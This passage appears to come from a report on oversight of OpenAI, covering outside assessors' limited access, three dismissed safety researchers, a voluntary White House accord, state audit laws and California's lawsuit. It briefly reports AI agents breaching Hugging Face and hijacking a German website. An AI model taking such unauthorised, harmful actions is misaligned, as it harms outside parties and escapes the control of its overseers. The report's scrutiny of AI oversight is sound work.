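- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training.

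Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September, since the assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack messages and can talk to only some staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Apollo's announcement confirms that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo's assessors can speak to.

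OpenAI says in its defence that it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that this is only the first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise that assessors will see some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. That is much more than METR had in August, when it couldn't query the main model behind the attack.

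The most restrictive term for skipped reviews may be the one in Apollo's agreement that bars it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo in passing about a missed review, as one told a director about the test in India, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined, but it could publish the claim only if it found other evidence.

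Transluce has a better chance of finding a case in which OpenAI ignored its own tests. The two organizations plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. Transluce may still miss an internal deployment that was never tested.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors also need employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to the Romanian news report *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* (Mediafax), OpenAI accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures. They replied that they had acted within their duties. Mowshowitz says all three had been closely involved with METR's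 report on the Hugging Face breach.

The three researchers wrote an open letter to OpenAI's board, the SSC and SAG, among others, warning that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from speaking openly. OpenAI replied that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI has not said what that breach was, so outsiders can't judge the dispute.

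Even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues who are unsure what they may tell an assessor now have a reason to say less. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing a rule that protects anyone who answers an assessor's question in good faith. Letting assessors choose whom to interview would also help, since management's list might leave out the person who knows about the missed review.

### The White House accord and the audit laws

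On September 29, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other major developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, committing to independent external auditors. An audit under the accord would reveal a skipped review only if the company asked its auditor to look for one and allowed the auditor to report it. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, so for now the accord adds little to what those four assessors can find.

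Two California laws could eventually do more. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters story, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, and that they establish a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. OpenAI supported both. Such a framework can make audits more trustworthy, but it will expose a skipped review only if the company is audited and the auditor compares approvals with what staff actually did.

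Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If a team gave a model internet access without approval in December 2026, an auditor might not review the decision for more than a year. Even after annual audits begin, an auditor could arrive 11 months after the event, but the agents' attack on Hugging Face took only three days. Annual audits can't stop a dangerous grant of access in time, though the prospect of an audit may make managers keep better records, and an auditor who reviews a year's decisions together may notice that one team never asks for approval.

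The companies' own disclosures aren't always prompt either. The Business Times reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in the spring of 2026 and turned it into a message board. It also reports that company officials learned of this weeks before it became public.

Both companies have asked for rules that would also bind their competitors. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessments and incident reports. In his November essay, Amodei suggested that new legislation could let a federal centre decide when developers must pause training. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that on December 1 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show their safeguards work before passing agreed limits on capability, but did not specify the limits. None of these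 proposals was law at the start of December.

A lawsuit may produce evidence sooner. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested those allegations yet. If the case goes ahead, the state could seek the on-call logs and staff messages that METR's investigation didn't cover, including any that show who let the tests resume on July 7.
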